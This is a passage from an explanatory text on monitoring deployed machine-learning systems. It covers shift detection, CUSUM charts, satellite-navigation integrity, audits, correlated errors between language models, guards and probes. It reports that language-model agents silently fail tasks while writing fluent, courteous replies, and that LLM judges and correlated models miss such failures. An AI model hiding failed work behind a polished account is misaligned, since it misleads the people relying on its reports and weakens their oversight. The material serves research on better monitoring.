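1. **Train.** Developers train a neural network whose last layer produces a range of plausible scores for each case instead of a single set. The average of these gives the prediction that users receive.
2. **Calibrate.** The software takes a random batch of held-out cases from the original source. It draws many alternative sets of predictions from the plausible range, counts how often each set differs from the average prediction, and records the highest rate of disagreement. Repeating this with many batches shows how high that maximum normally goes.
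3. **Deploy.** The software repeats the calculation on a batch of new, unlabelled cases. It raises an alarm if the maximum disagreement exceeds, say, 95% of the values from calibration.

For instance, if the maximum disagreement exceeded 12% in only one of 20 calibration batches, a new batch with 30% disagreement would trigger the alarm. The hospital does not need to keep the training data for this, which helps when they are private medical records.

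Nguyen and colleagues prove guarantees for an idealised version that makes yes-or-no predictions and searches every sufficiently accurate model of a given type. When no such model disagrees more on the new data than on the old, the false-alarm rate stays close to the chosen level, provided there was enough training data. When disagreement does rise, the number of new cases needed to detect it is at most proportional to

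(d + ln(1/β)) / (ξ − 2ε)²

Here ξ is the largest rise in any alternative's disagreement, ε is the deployed model's original error rate, β is the accepted chance of a miss and d measures how varied the alternatives are. With an original error rate of 5%, detecting a rise of 30 percentage points would take about a quarter as many cases as detecting a rise of 20 points. The working version only approximates this search, because it samples alternatives only from the network's last layer.

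The detection guarantee has an exception because D3M compares the highest disagreement on new data with the highest on old data, and these may come from different alternative models. If one alternative already disagreed widely on the old data, another can start to disagree on the new data without exceeding that level. The detection rate is then no better than roughly the false-alarm rate, and collecting more cases does not improve it. A more accurate original model makes this less likely because it leaves less room for alternatives to disagree.

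D3M also assumes that the relation between inputs and outcomes has not changed. If both pressure sensors drift together, every weighting gives the same wrong answer, so there is no disagreement to detect. D3M would miss the new infection in the sepsis example for the same reason.

Disagreement can also rise while the deployed model remains correct. If the factory's model relies only on sensor A, a fault in sensor B makes the alternative models disagree but does not affect the deployed model. Nguyen and colleagues' proof that more disagreement means more error rests on a condition that cannot be met. It requires disagreement to rise by at least 2(κ + ε), where κ is the most that the probability of any event may differ between old and new inputs, and ε is an error tolerance above zero. Disagreement is such an event, so its probability can rise by at most κ. The case that an alarm signals lost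 accuracy therefore depends on the experiments.

In the main hospital experiment, a model predicted whether patients on general medical wards would die within 14 days. Nguyen and colleagues trained it on admissions before 2018 and tracked its performance over half-year periods afterwards. Performance hardly changed, and D3M raised few alarms. They then trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and tested it on mixtures that included other ages. Performance fell clearly as the share of other ages grew, and D3M detected the change. Every other method they compared also detected it, including methods that look only for shifted inputs. The few alarms in the first test are therefore better evidence for D3M than the detection in the second.

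Detection was less reliable on small batches. With 50 unlabelled cases and a 10% false-alarm level, D3M caught the deterioration in 99% of tests on tissue images from different hospitals. On heart-disease records, it caught the deterioration in 69% of tests on average, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points between training runs. With that much variation, a hospital that trained its monitor only once would not know how reliable it was.

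### Checking outcomes without inflating false alarms

Monitoring outcomes avoids these assumptions about the shift, but repeated checking makes false alarms more likely. If a hospital tests each week's results separately, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, the chance of at least one false alarm over a year is 93% even if nothing has changed. Testing all the accumulated data each week also raises this chance, though more slowly. The hospital could make every test stricter to compensate, but it would then take longer to detect real problems.

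Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, use confidence limits that remain valid however often someone checks them. They calculate an upper limit on the model's original error rate from held-out cases. They then update a lower limit on the error rate in use as labelled outcomes arrive, and raise an alarm when the lower limit exceeds the upper one by more than an agreed tolerance. The probability of *ever* raising a false alarm stays below a chosen level, such as 5%. The method allows labels to arrive late or in batches.

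This caution makes the alarm less sensitive. In one simulation, the upper limit was about 2.5 percentage points above the error rate measured on 1,000 held-out cases, and the alarm allowed for a further 5 points. It therefore sounded only when the lower limit on the new error rate was about 7.5 points above the original measurement.

The test does not flag harmless changes, which can be hard to identify by eye. When Podkopaev and Ramdas altered images of handwritten digits, moving the digits within the frame looked mildest to a person but harmed the network's performance most.

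The test and the method in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) both track the average error rate since deployment, so if the rate drifts, a long period with few errors can hide a later failure. If a model makes 5% errors on its first 10,000 cases and 15% afterwards, its average does not reach 10% until another 10,000 cases have passed. With a tolerance of 5 points, even a test that used the exact average would have to wait that long. Podkopaev and Ramdas note that a monitor can start a fresh test at every case and raise an alarm when any of them does, which keeps early successes from diluting later errors. The probability of a false alarm then grows with time, but the average time between false alarms is still controlled.

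### How long a CUSUM chart takes

The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, is a simple way to run all those fresh tests at once. Suppose a hospital knows that its model normally makes 5% errors and wants to detect a rise to 8%. It keeps a running score S, which starts at 0 and changes with each labelled case:

S_new = max(0, S_old + s)

The increment s is the logarithm of how much more likely the result is at an 8% error rate than at 5%:

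- for an error, s = ln(0.08 / 0.05) = 0.470
- for a correct answer, s = ln(0.92 / 0.95) = −0.032

One error therefore cancels out about 15 correct answers. At a 5% error rate the increments average −0.007, so the score keeps returning to 0. At 8% they average +0.0081 and the score climbs. The reset prevents a long healthy period from offsetting later errors.

The hospital raises an alarm when S reaches ln(50,000), or 10.8. A result proved by the statistician Gary Lorden in 1971 implies that false alarms will then be at least 50,000 cases apart on average, or about five years at 200 labelled cases a week. After a real rise to 8%, S takes roughly 1,340 cases (10.8 / 0.0081) to reach the limit.

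Those cases take 6.7 weeks to arrive. If each outcome takes 30 days to become known, the alarm comes about 11 weeks after the change. By then the model has handled about 2,200 cases and made about 66 more errors than it would have at the old rate.

The delay depends heavily on the size of the change and on how rare the errors are. In this table the hospital adjusts the increments to each change, and the other conditions stay the same:

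| Change in error rate | Labelled cases needed | Weeks to detection, including the label delay |
|---|---|---|
| 5% to 15% | about 150 | 5 |
| 5% to 8% | about 1,340 | 11 |
| 5% to 6% | about 10,900 | 59 |
| 0.5% to 0.8% | about 14,150 | 75 |

*Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) likewise finds that larger increases in error are detected sooner on average. Detecting the largest change in the table takes five weeks, nearly all of it spent waiting for labels, so a better statistical test would barely shorten the delay. The number of cases matters far more when errors are rare. The error rate rises by the same proportion in the last row as in the second, but detecting the rise in the last row takes nearly a year and a half. The rarest errors in a safety-critical system may also be the most serious.

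If the hospital allowed one false alarm per 5,000 cases instead of one per 50,000, it would detect the rise from 5% to 8% only about ten days sooner. The choice of target error rate matters more. A chart tuned to detect 8% will usually miss a lasting rise to 6%, because the score falls on average whenever the error rate is below about 6.4%.

These figures also hold only if the labelled cases are representative of all cases. If the hospital learns outcomes only for patients whom the model flagged, the chart cannot show a rise in missed disease.

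### Testing by betting

CUSUM needs a known starting error rate and a specific change to look for. Prinster and colleagues instead test whether new prediction errors come from the same distribution as earlier ones. For each labelled case, their software calculates p, the share of known cases whose prediction error was at least as large as that case's. If nothing has changed, p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

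They describe the test as a gambler betting against the claim that nothing has changed. She starts with $1 and bets that p will be small, as it would be if errors had grown. One such bet multiplies her money by 1.5 − p. If nothing has changed, this factor averages 1, so she can't expect to profit. By a theorem called Ville's inequality, the chance of her money ever reaching $100 is then at most 1 in 100, however long she plays. If the monitor raises its alarm at $100, the hospital can check it after every case and still have at most a 1% chance of a false alarm.

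If errors grow so much that p always falls between 0 and 0.5, she turns $1 into $100 in about 21 cases. But she would usually lose money while nothing was wrong, and after 500 normal cases she would need about another 100 cases to win it back. The software limits these losses by dividing the money among different bets and a reserve that is not bet, and by shifting money between them according to past results.

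A test of this kind would also raise an alarm when a hospital merely admits more young patients. Prinster and colleagues therefore run a second test on the inputs alone. When it detects a shift, the software estimates how much more common each kind of patient has become and weights the earlier cases to match. The combination of the two tests suggests a cause:

- If only the input test reacts, the shift is mild and the software has adapted to it.
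- If both react, the new inputs are too different from the old ones for the software to adapt.
- If only the main test reacts, the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed.

This diagnosis can be wrong when two changes happen together. If a new infection arrives while the patients are also getting older, both tests may detect a change, and the software will then attribute it to the patients' ages.

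On medical spending data, the weighted test detected a harmful change after an average of 116 labelled cases, compared with 537 for Podkopaev and Ramdas's test at the same 1% false-alarm level. It was also more than three times as fast on two other data sets. However, Podkopaev and Ramdas's test detects only an increase in error, while a betting test such as the weighted one can react to any change in the distribution, including one that makes predictions better. The experiments also supplied each label immediately. With 200 cases a week and a 30-day wait for each label, detection after 116 cases would take about five weeks.

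The false-alarm guarantee requires that new cases do not depend on the order in which earlier ones arrived. The first four versions of the paper omitted this condition, and Prinster and colleagues later published a counterexample to their original theorem. They say the correction does not affect their experiments.

### Monitoring chest X-ray software

Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, tried several kinds of monitoring on two commercial products that read chest X-rays. They simulated live use with past X-rays from two National Health Service (NHS) trusts in Britain, 898 from one and 564 from the other. The service runs on a platform made by Newton's Tree, a company with which at least one author is affiliated.

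The software monitored inputs by converting each image into a list of numbers and flagging images unusually far from the average. It flagged 78 at the first site, and about 90% of these had problems such as poor positioning. But the method used the same images to set the alarm threshold, so that slightly fewer than a tenth of any collection would exceed it. It can therefore find the most unusual images in a collection, but the number flagged doesn't show whether images are getting worse.

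Luis and colleagues monitored two software products with CUSUM charts, which compared how often the software reported each finding with the rate expected for the patient's age and sex. The charts signalled a change for three findings from one product and one from the other. Each finding needed two charts, one for increases and one for decreases, and each chart had about a 5% chance of a false alarm. A product with 20 findings would therefore produce about two false alarms on average. The researchers acknowledge that some of their signals may be due to chance. They had no correct diagnoses to compare with the software's findings, so they could not check whether it had become less accurate.

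The researchers also recorded how often human readers accepted the software's findings. At the second site, the fitted rate of agreement rose from about 70% to about 83% over ten sessions. Readers could have learned when to trust the software, or they could have stopped checking it carefully. Because the correct diagnoses were not available, there is no way to tell from this study which explanation is right. No individual reader's record crossed the limit for a confirmed change, and agreement at the first site did not rise.

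The platform deleted its raw data after 30 days, and the researchers lost the second site's input and output records because they tried to extract them too late. A monitor that waits 30 days for outcomes, as in the CUSUM example, could lose its predictions the same way, just as the outcomes arrive.

### Software agents that fail silently

Language models increasingly work as agents, which carry out tasks by using other software. An agent may stop before finishing a task and still write a fluent reply. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) call it a *silent failure* when an agent misses its goal without producing an error or a crash.

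Naagarajan and Streif built a benchmark, SILENT-Bench, from tasks in which an agent serves simulated airline or shop customers. A program checks whether the final state of the company's database is correct, so an agent cannot pass by giving a polite but false account of its work. Of the 660 runs in the main set, 596 failed. They replayed the failures and found that only 66 contained an action that made the goal impossible to reach. In most of the others the agent gave up, so there was no harmful action for a monitor to catch.

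They compared several monitors that had no examples of failure to learn from. The table gives the AUC of each:

| What the monitor used | AUC |
|---|---|
| Distance of the agent's internal activity from that in successful runs | 0.79 |
| Number of steps | 0.72 |
| Length of the transcript | 0.64 |
| Difference between the run's text and that of successful runs | 0.55 |
| Another language model's judgement of the transcript | 0.43 |

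Using a second language model as a judge is a common way to monitor agents, but here the judge labelled 99% of the runs as failures. Even the probabilities behind its verdicts ranked the runs no better than chance. A successful run can end with the same courteous handover to a human as a failed one, and the difference is in the database. Naagarajan and Streif tested only one judge with one prompt, but they cite similar work in which no combination of five judges and five prompting strategies scored above 0.65.

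The simpler monitors were unstable. Failed runs tended to be longer than successful ones for the airline but slightly shorter for the shop. In a related set of runs, the text comparison's score fell from 0.81 to 0.55 when a different language model played the customer. A company could therefore test such a monitor on simulated customers and get a score that is a poor guide to how well it works with real ones.

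The monitor of internal activity did better, but its score fell to 0.62 on failures in which no tool had reported an error, where a monitor is needed most. The agent also failed nine times in ten, so the results may not apply to more capable systems. The monitor still needed ground truth, because someone had to confirm which runs had succeeded before it could learn to recognize success.

Any such monitor is less useful when failures are rare. Suppose it catches half of all failures and wrongly flags 10% of successful runs. If 1% of 10,000 runs fail, it will flag 50 failures and 990 successes, so fewer than one alert in 20 will be a real failure. Naagarajan and Streif recommend using the scores to decide which runs people should review first.

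## Checking the system against independent measurements

The monitors for software agents still needed someone to confirm which runs had succeeded, and in a hospital that can take weeks. A second measurement of the same quantity can expose an error much sooner, as the Loran-C receiver could have done on the Royal Majesty. But a second measurement costs money, and it helps only if it doesn't go wrong for the same reason as the first.

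### Integrity in satellite navigation

Pilots descending through cloud cannot look outside to check the position on their display, so aviation authorities specify in unusual detail how wrong that position may be, and for how long, before the system must warn the crew. Navigation engineers use *integrity* to mean how far a user can trust a system's information, including the system's ability to warn in time when that information is unsafe to use.

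EGNOS is a European service that checks the signals of GPS satellites. Engineers know exactly where its ground stations are, so the stations can measure the error in each signal. The service then sends corrections and error limits to aircraft through separate satellites. The European Union's *EGNOS Safety of Life (SoL) for Aviation Service Definition Document* (2024) defines the main terms:

- **Alert limit:** the largest position error allowed without a warning.
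- **Time to alert:** the longest allowed delay between the position going out of tolerance and the warning.
- **Integrity risk:** the probability that the error exceeds the alert limit and the user gets no warning within the time to alert.
- **Protection level:** a limit on the position error that the receiver calculates for itself, wide enough that the true error should almost never exceed it.

Engineers use the term *hazardously misleading information* for a dangerously wrong position estimate that comes without a timely warning. Two thresholds define this kind of concealed failure. The alert limit sets how large an error counts as a divergence, and the time to alert is the longest acceptable delay in detecting it.

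The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) sets the figures. For APV-I, a type of approach in which satellite signals guide the aircraft's height as well as its course, they are:

| Requirement | Figure |
|---|---|
| Accuracy, 95% of the time | 16 m horizontally, 20 m vertically |
| Alert limit | 40 m horizontally, 50 m vertically |
| Time to alert | 10 seconds |
| Integrity risk | 2 in 10 million per approach |
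| Risk of losing the service | 8 in a million per 15 seconds |
| Availability | 99% to 99.999% |

The receiver can't measure its true error, so it compares the protection level with the alert limit. If the protection level is larger, the receiver declares the service unavailable, even if the position happens to be accurate. ICAO's requirements allow such interruptions far more often than silent errors. For a 150-second approach, the service may drop out in one approach in 12,500, but may mislead the pilot in only one in 5 million. For EGNOS, the European Union commits to the integrity figure in full, but even in the core of the service area it promises only that the risk of an interruption stays below 1 in 10,000 per 15 seconds, about 12 times ICAO's limit.

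### How a receiver tests its satellites

A receiver can also check satellites against one another. It needs four to calculate its position and correct its clock. A fifth lets it detect that one of them is wrong, and a sixth lets it work out which. The textbook chapter *Advanced RAIM* (the letters stand for receiver autonomous integrity monitoring) explains the principle with two readings, y₁ and y₂, of a single unknown quantity. Each has normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. The best estimate is their average, and the test uses their difference:

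t = (y₂ − y₁) / √2

If both readings are healthy, t has a standard normal distribution, whatever the true value is. Readings of 0 and 10 give a t of about 7, which would practically never happen by chance, so at least one reading is almost certainly faulty. A satellite navigation receiver calculates its position once from all the satellites and again without the suspected one, and raises an alarm if the two positions are too far apart. This test resembles the residual test that engineers apply to a Kalman filter, but it compares simultaneous measurements with each other rather than a measurement with a prediction.

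Small faults can escape the test. An alarm threshold of 4 would produce a false alarm in about one healthy test in 16,000. A fault of size b in one reading shifts t by b/√2 and the average by b/2. To trigger the alarm 99.9% of the time, b must be about 10, which shifts the average by 5. If the receiver may miss no more than one fault in 1,000, its protection level must allow for an error of about 5, although ordinary noise in the average has a standard deviation of only 0.7.

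The share of faults the receiver may miss depends on how common faults are. If a satellite develops a fault in one approach in 100,000, and the integrity risk must stay below 2 in 10 million, the test may miss one dangerous fault in 50. *Advanced RAIM* adds up the risk from every combination of faults that engineers consider possible, so they must know beforehand how often each combination occurs.

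The check also depends on the faults being separate. If both readings in the example are wrong by the same amount, t does not change, just as the Royal Majesty's two dead-reckoned positions agreed while both drifted. Faults of this kind have affected the Russian GLONASS satellites twice, once when operators adjusted the clock reference for some satellites before others. In the worst case, a shared fault can shift a receiver's calculated position by any amount while its measurements stay perfectly consistent. Receivers can guard against this by using satellites from several systems with separate ground control. Aviation engineers consider shared faults in two systems at the same time unlikely enough to ignore.

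A fault can also stay harmless until something else changes. Walter, Enge and DeCleene (2012), in *Integrity Lessons from the WAAS Integrity Performance Panel*, give an example from the US counterpart of EGNOS. An aircraft has eight satellites in view, and a 25-metre error in one satellite's signal shifts the calculated height by only 4 metres, well within the protection level of 33.3 metres. If the aircraft then loses a different satellite, low on the horizon, the same fault shifts the height by 50 metres. The protection level rises only to 48.6 metres, below the alert limit of 50, so the receiver would still report the position as safe. Checking the final position while all eight satellites are in view would not reveal the fault, but checking the individual signal would, because the error is more than ten times that signal's standard deviation. A vehicle that combines several sensors could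 have the same problem when one of them fails.

### What carries over to learned systems

Designers can write requirements in this form for almost any system. For the warehouse robot with a safety margin of 0.20 metres, they could state a small upper limit on the probability that the robot overestimates the clear distance ahead by more than 0.20 metres for over a tenth of a second without making an emergency stop. Such a requirement at least defines what counts as a failure and how quickly the robot must react.

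Navigation engineers also apply the limit to every approach separately. Walter and colleagues explain that extra safety at another airport, or at other times of day, cannot compensate for a period when the risk is too high. A camera system that is reliable in clear weather but poor in fog would fail this requirement, even if its average performance across all weather were excellent.

The protection level is much harder to transfer, because it requires a trusted description of how large the errors can be and how often they occur, which is difficult to get even for satellites. Walter and colleagues illustrate the problem with 3,000 simulated errors, of which 2,900 have a standard deviation of 1 and 100 have a standard deviation of 2. On an ordinary graph they look like a single normal distribution. An engineer who fitted a normal distribution to them would expect an error beyond five standard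 deviations once in 1.7 million cases, but one would occur about once in 3,400.

Nobody can collect enough data to measure error rates of 1 in 10 million directly. The panel that reviewed the US system instead combined data from extreme conditions with physical knowledge of what causes the errors, and added large safety margins. The panel also needed *threat models*, which describe each kind of fault, its size and its likelihood. Walter and colleagues call these the most important lesson and what the original design most lacked.

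Engineers know the physics behind a satellite clock's drift, but they cannot list the ways a learned perception system may misread a street. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, add that difficult cases do not seem to become rarer as developers examine more of them. Learned components also fail too often for the satellite calculation to carry over. If a neural network misjudged one situation in 100, a check would have to miss no more than one error in 50,000 to meet the same limit of 2 in 10 million.

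Some researchers try to estimate the missing probabilities while the system is running. Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance*, simulated a line of vehicles that read speed-limit signs. Their software measures how far each camera image is from the training images and combines the result with the vehicles' speed and spacing to estimate whether the situation is safe. If an image differs too much, the vehicles switch to a simpler driving mode. However, unfamiliar data does not necessarily mean that the system is wrong. A hospital's data, for example, can change simply because it admits more young patients. The paper is also inconsistent about when the software should flag an image. One sentence requires an unusual result in all three colour channels, and the next requires it in any one of them. The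 method is an early attempt at an error model, and engineers could not yet base a protection level on it.

### Proof tests

Some equipment does nothing for years and must then work immediately. An emergency shutdown valve in a chemical plant normally stays open. If it rusts in that position, every display remains normal until the valve has to close. *Functional safety* engineers, who design equipment that brings a plant to a safe state, therefore schedule *proof tests*, in which someone operates the valve to see whether it works.

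Let λ be the rate of dangerous failures that no automatic check detects, and T the time between tests. If the valve worked at the last test, the probability that it has failed t hours later is 1 − e^(−λt), which is close to λt when that number is small. This rises steadily from 0 to λT before the next test, so its average is

average unavailability ≈ λT / 2

With a failure rate of one in a million per hour and a test every year (8,760 hours), the valve's average unavailability is 0.0044. If the valve is needed once every ten years, it will be stuck when needed about once in 2,300 years. A fault stays hidden for half a year on average. Monthly tests would reduce the average unavailability to 0.0004 and the hidden period to about two weeks.

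This assumes that a test finds every dangerous fault. Suppose it finds only 90% of them, for instance because the technician closes the valve without the pressure it would face in an emergency, and the other 10% stay hidden until the plant replaces the valve after 20 years. With yearly tests, the average unavailability is then 0.0127, nearly three times as high as with a test that finds every fault. More frequent tests cannot reduce it below 0.0088, because that much comes from the faults that the test misses.

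A hospital can apply proof tests to AI by regularly scanning a test object of known composition and checking the software's report. This can reveal a damaged scanner, a broken data connection or the wrong software version. But a fixed model gives the same answer whenever it receives the same image, so a stored set of test images cannot show that a new disease has appeared or that the patient population has changed. The formula also assumes that faults arise at random while the equipment is in use. A gap in a model's training is present from the first day, and the software will pass the test every year if the test does not involve that gap. The hospital has to check new cases to find such errors.

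### Random audits

In a random audit, someone establishes the right answer for a random sample of the system's decisions. If the system is wrong in a share p of cases, the probability that n audited cases include at least one error is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If a system errs in 0.5% of cases, an audit of 300 cases has a 78% chance of finding at least one error. Even if all 300 are correct, the true error rate could be about 1%, because a system with that rate would get 300 cases in a row right about 5% of the time. As a rule of thumb, n cases without an error rule out rates above 3/n with 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above one in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 correct cases, and one in a million takes about 3 million. Audits can confirm that a system is fairly reliable, but not that it meets aviation standards.

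The share of cases an organisation audits determines how many errors occur before it finds one. If it audits 5% of them, each error has a 1 in 20 chance of being in the sample, so on average the first error it finds is the twentieth to occur. A lower error rate doesn't change this average, but the 20 errors take longer to accumulate.

Britain has too few radiologists, and software that recognises normal chest X-rays could relieve them of much routine work. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the software could report on these X-rays without a radiologist reading them. UK regulations currently forbid this because a human operator must sign every report. Autonomous reporting would also remove a safeguard, since hospitals now find mistakes through discrepancy audits of radiologists' reports, which are impossible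 if no radiologist has read the image. Hospitals also cannot rely on staff to report harm afterwards, because staff rarely report harm from medical devices.

Nash and colleagues therefore suggest that radiologists read a random selection of the X-rays that the software has cleared. These images already exist, so checking them adds no risk for patients, whereas randomly catheterising patients to find missed heart disease would.

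The article does not propose a sample size, but an example shows what an audit might achieve. Nash and colleagues cite studies in which software caught over 99% of abnormal X-rays but recognised only 28% to 67% of normal ones. Suppose a hospital takes 10,000 X-rays, 1,000 of them abnormal, and its software catches 99% of the abnormal ones and clears half of the normal ones. It clears 4,510 X-rays, including 10 abnormal ones. If the software deteriorates and catches only 95% of abnormal X-rays, it clears 50 of them.

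| | Share of abnormal X-rays caught | |
|---|---|---|
| | 99% | 95% |
| Abnormal X-rays cleared | 10 of 4,510 | 50 of 4,550 |
| Expected number in an audit of 300 | 0.7 | 3.3 |
| Chance of finding at least one | about 50% | about 97% |
| Chance of finding at least three | about 3% | about 65% |

A single error in the audit would mean little, because the healthy software produces one in about half of audits. If the hospital investigates only after three errors, it will rarely raise a false alarm, but it will miss the deterioration about a third of the time.

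The radiologists who read the sample can make mistakes too. If they overlook a fifth of the abnormal X-rays that the software cleared, the audit underestimates the error rate by a fifth. People and software both struggle to see the faintest tumours, so they are likely to miss some of the same ones. A follow-up CT scan or a record of which patients developed cancer would be better ground truth, though it would cost more or take much longer to get. The hospital should also choose the sample in a way that the software can't predict or influence.

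### When two checks miss the same thing

Two checks that each miss 1% of errors will together miss only 0.01% if their failures are independent. Suppose instead that a tenth of each check's misses are *common-cause failures*, in which a single cause makes both checks miss the same error. Both checks then miss 0.1% of errors because of the shared cause, and about another 0.008% (0.9% × 0.9%) through independent failures. The total is about 0.11%, more than ten times the rate for fully independent checks. Adding a third check with the same weakness would still leave 0.1% of errors undetected.

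Two checks can miss the same cases even if they share no component, because some cases are harder than others. Suppose 2% of cases are hard, and each check misses a random half of those and nothing else. Each check then misses 1% of all cases. Both checks miss a quarter of the hard cases, or 0.5% of all cases, which is 50 times the 0.01% expected if their failures were independent.

In 1986, the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment testing whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a missile-defence program from the same specification, without working together. The researchers ran every version on a million random inputs, and 23 of the 27 gave correct results more than 99.9% of the time. But at least two versions failed on the same input 1,255 times, far more often than independence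 would predict. Different programmers had made similar mistakes in the difficult parts of the problem.

Bloomfield and Rushby think there is little doubt that diverse components usually make a system more reliable, and the experiment does not show that a second program is useless. But it is hard to know how much reliability the second program adds. If two programs each fail once in 10,000 demands and their failures are independent, both will fail together once in 100 million demands. Confirming that rate by testing would take about 300 million demands without a joint failure. If a tenth of the failures have a shared cause, the joint failure rate is about one in 100,000. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, engineers can justify modest confidence in independence, and can find evidence against it, but cannot feasibly confirm it well enough to multiply the two failure rates.

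### Language models that share mistakes

Developers who use one language model to check another depend on the two making different mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested whether models do, using two public collections of answers to multiple-choice questions. In one, 71 models had answered 14,042 questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. In the other, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

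Models from the same company or with the same underlying design tended to agree more. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated connection between them. Kim and colleagues also summarise parallel work from the same year by Goel and co-workers, who likewise found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Their measure corrects for accuracy and accounts for the probabilities a model gives to each answer.

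Part of this agreement may come from errors in the answer key. If the key is wrong, models that all give the right answer will appear to share a mistake. A plausible wrong option could also lead independent models to the same mistake. For someone who relies on a second model as a check, that mistake is just as harmful as one caused by a shared design.

Suppose two models are each right 90% of the time on questions with three wrong options. If their errors were independent and random, they would agree on a wrong answer in 0.3% of cases, and one in 240 of their shared answers would be wrong. If they are instead both wrong on the same 5% of questions, and choose the same wrong option on 60% of those, one in 29 of their shared answers is wrong. Agreement is still some evidence that an answer is right, but much weaker than it would be if the errors were independent.

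The same effect distorts evaluations. Kim and colleagues used one model as a judge, scoring other models against its answers instead of the correct ones. Weaker models scored higher than they should have because mistakes they shared with the judge counted as correct, while stronger models lost points on questions they got right and the judge got wrong. The researchers recommend checking each pairing of model and judge against the correct answers before trusting its scores.

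More recent work has found similar patterns in other tasks. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. On average, the correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. If the errors are equally large, averaging n forecasts with correlation ρ multiplies the variance of the error by

ρ + (1 − ρ)/n

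Averaging the forecasts of three models whose errors have a correlation of 0.77 reduces the standard deviation of the error by only 8%. At a correlation of 0.2, the midpoint of the 0.1 to 0.3 range the paper cites for human forecasters, it would fall by 32%. The human figures come from an earlier study, so they are only a rough comparison. Some correlation is unavoidable because surprising events make every forecaster wrong in the same direction.

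In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but the models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, so they could outvote the models that were right. A hospital that sent only disputed answers to an expert would never review a mistake that all its models agreed on.

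### Guards that do not learn

A check that works differently from the AI is less likely to fail for the same reasons. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend adding *guards*, simple components that engineers can analyse completely and that override the AI when it breaks a safety rule. For example, an AI system may fly an unmanned aircraft freely within a permitted block of airspace. If the aircraft approaches the edge, a conventional navigation system detects this and a conventional guidance system takes over. The guard does not have to interpret the AI's decisions, and its assurance does not depend on how the AI was trained.

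In a nuclear plant, a control system runs the plant efficiently, a limitation system intervenes if conditions approach the edge of a safe range, and a separate shutdown system stops the reactor if they go beyond it. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, explain that such protection can rely on limits for pressure, temperature and flow instead of a detailed picture of the reactor core. The safety claim depends on the shutdown system, which engineers have analysed most thoroughly. The limitation system reduces the number of emergency shutdowns, which are disruptive and expensive. At the end of 2024, none of the company or national AI safety frameworks that Bloomfield and Rushby had examined mentioned guards, diversity or layers of this kind.

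A self-driving car is harder to check independently. A conventional program can check whether a planned manoeuvre leaves enough distance to every object on the car's internal map but, like the warehouse robot's braking check, it cannot protect a pedestrian who is missing from that map. No simple instrument can detect a person in the road the way a gauge measures pressure in a pipe, and software that recognises people usually has to be trained to do so.

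One compromise is a basic emergency brake that uses radar and treats anything solid ahead as an obstacle, without having to identify it. However, forward collisions are only some of the 37 accident categories in a US study cited by Bloomfield and Rushby. In tests by the American Automobile Association, existing emergency brakes were somewhat effective against rear-end collisions but did not prevent side collisions at intersections. A more sensitive brake would also stop the car for harmless objects such as an empty cardboard box, and sudden braking can itself cause an accident.

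Designers could instead give the guard its own learned perception, with different sensors and training data. This may well make the car safer, but the two systems can still miss the same difficult cases, and when they disagree, the car needs a way to decide which is right. An Uber test car failed at this in Arizona in 2018, when it hit and killed a pedestrian walking a bicycle. It had cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The car first detected her 5.6 seconds before the collision, but its software changed its classification from vehicle to other, back to vehicle, and later to bicycle, unknown and bicycle again. Having several sensors did not help, because the software combined their measurements so poorly that it never correctly predicted her path.

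Bloomfield and Rushby favour having several perception systems maintain one map and constantly predict what the sensors should detect next. If a car ahead suddenly disappears from view, the prediction fails, and a slower process looks for an explanation, such as a white truck that the cameras cannot distinguish from the clouds behind it. This method cannot catch an object that the system never detected, so they keep a conventional emergency brake as the final safeguard and claim only that the learned layers would reduce how often the car needs it.

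They also suggest using different guards in different conditions, such as radar and emergency braking in dense traffic, and cameras that look further ahead and don't use learned software on highways. The car would then need a reliable way to recognise which conditions it was in. Sometimes it is easier to change the task. A driverless shuttle bus needs sophisticated perception if it shares a street with pedestrians. Giving it an isolated track removes that need, but the bus can then go only where there is track.

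## Reading what the model believes from its internal state

Guards and audits check a network from the outside. Developers can also examine its *activations*, the numbers it computes between input and output. These may contain information that the output leaves out, just as the Royal Majesty's receiver registered a loss of satellites that the main console did not show. To extract one kind of fact from the activations, developers can train a small classifier called a *probe*.

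### How a probe works

Suppose researchers want a probe that separates true statements from false ones:

1. They collect statements whose truth they know, such as "22 + 59 = 81" and "22 + 59 = 237".
2. They run each statement through the network and record the activations at one layer as a list of numbers, a.
3. They find weights w and a constant b such that p = σ(w·a + b) is close to 1 for true statements and close to 0 for false ones. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The network itself does not change.
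4. They test the probe on new statements.

A simpler version sets w to the difference between the average activations for true and false statements.

If the probe does well on new statements, the activations contain information that separates the two groups, but the network may not use it. To show that the taxi network used its record of the taxi's position, Beckmann and colleagues had to edit the record and check that the next turn changed.

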